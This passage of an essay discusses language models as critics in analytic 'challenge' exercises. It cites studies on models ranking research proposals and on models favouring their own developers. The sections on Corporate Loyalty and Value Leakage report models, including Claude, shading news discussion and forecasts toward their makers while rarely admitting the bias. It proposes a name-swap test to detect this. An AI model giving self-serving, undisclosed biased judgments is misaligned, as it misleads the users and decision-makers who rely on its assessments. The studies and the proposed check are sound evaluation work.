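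A language model is better suited to listing assumptions than to arguing in a meeting. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a demonstration in which Scott Roberts had GPT-4 list the assumptions in a report on North Korean IT workers. It found about 30, of "varying quality". Because the program had cut the report into pieces, GPT-4 often listed a claim as an assumption when the evidence for it was elsewhere in the report. Newer models can read a whole report at once, which should reduce that error. Nobody compared the list with one made by analysts, so the demonstration does not show whether GPT-4 found the assumptions that mattered.

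Models could also help a small challenge office search far more files than its staff can read. The former AMAN officers whose book INSS reviewed expected a growing gap between the amount of intelligence and what the office could review. They also worried that people increasingly trust whatever an automated system produces.

### Judging which objections matter

A critic who lists 30 assumptions has to say which three deserve a leader's time. Models have done badly on a similar task. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored AI safety proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* then tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and their scores clearly differed, asking which proposal in each pair was better.

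The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With so few pairs, chance can shift a score by about ten points, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most other models scored even closer to 50 per cent, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

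*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, and a good devil's advocate will sometimes disagree with them. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, while the models gave a single judgment. But the models' choices looked almost random even on pairs where the experts felt sure, so models are not yet a reliable guide to which premise matters most.

Models do better once somebody has chosen the question. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments on fixed problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Members could therefore choose the premises that matter in the two exercises and ask a model how to test them.

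### Whether a company's own model can be independent

A company is unlikely to show its unreleased data to a competitor's model, so the critic with the best access will probably be one it built itself. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their own makers than to the other companies. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba didn't show this pattern. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total loyalty, which a reader of one answer would be unlikely to notice.

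In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in forecasts. Claude models gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting to users considering an investment in Anthropic than to users considering one in OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that its estimate was biased. Its forecasts of whether language models would lead to AGI also favoured Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias on either question. Many of the effects were small, and Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

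Telling a model to be fair does not reliably remove its bias. In one grading test, the instruction removed the bias from Anthropic's coding agent but not from OpenAI's.

The chair of a company exercise could use the same method to check an AI model serving as a critic. The chair would write a memo with invented facts, in which one company cites another as its reason for refusing to delay, and give the model two versions with the company names swapped. If the model rates the argument as more convincing when its own developer is the one refusing, the chair should not use it to rate the real argument. The facts have to be invented because real companies differ in ways that could justify different ratings.

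Exchanging two developers' names would not reveal a bias that favours every developer equally. All developers benefit if investors and governments believe that AGI is near and that being first is decisive, so a model may tend to agree with those claims whichever developer is named. Using models from several companies might not help, because they could share this bias. A company's own model can still look for missing sources and arithmetic errors, since people can check what it finds, but people with no stake in the company should rate the premises.
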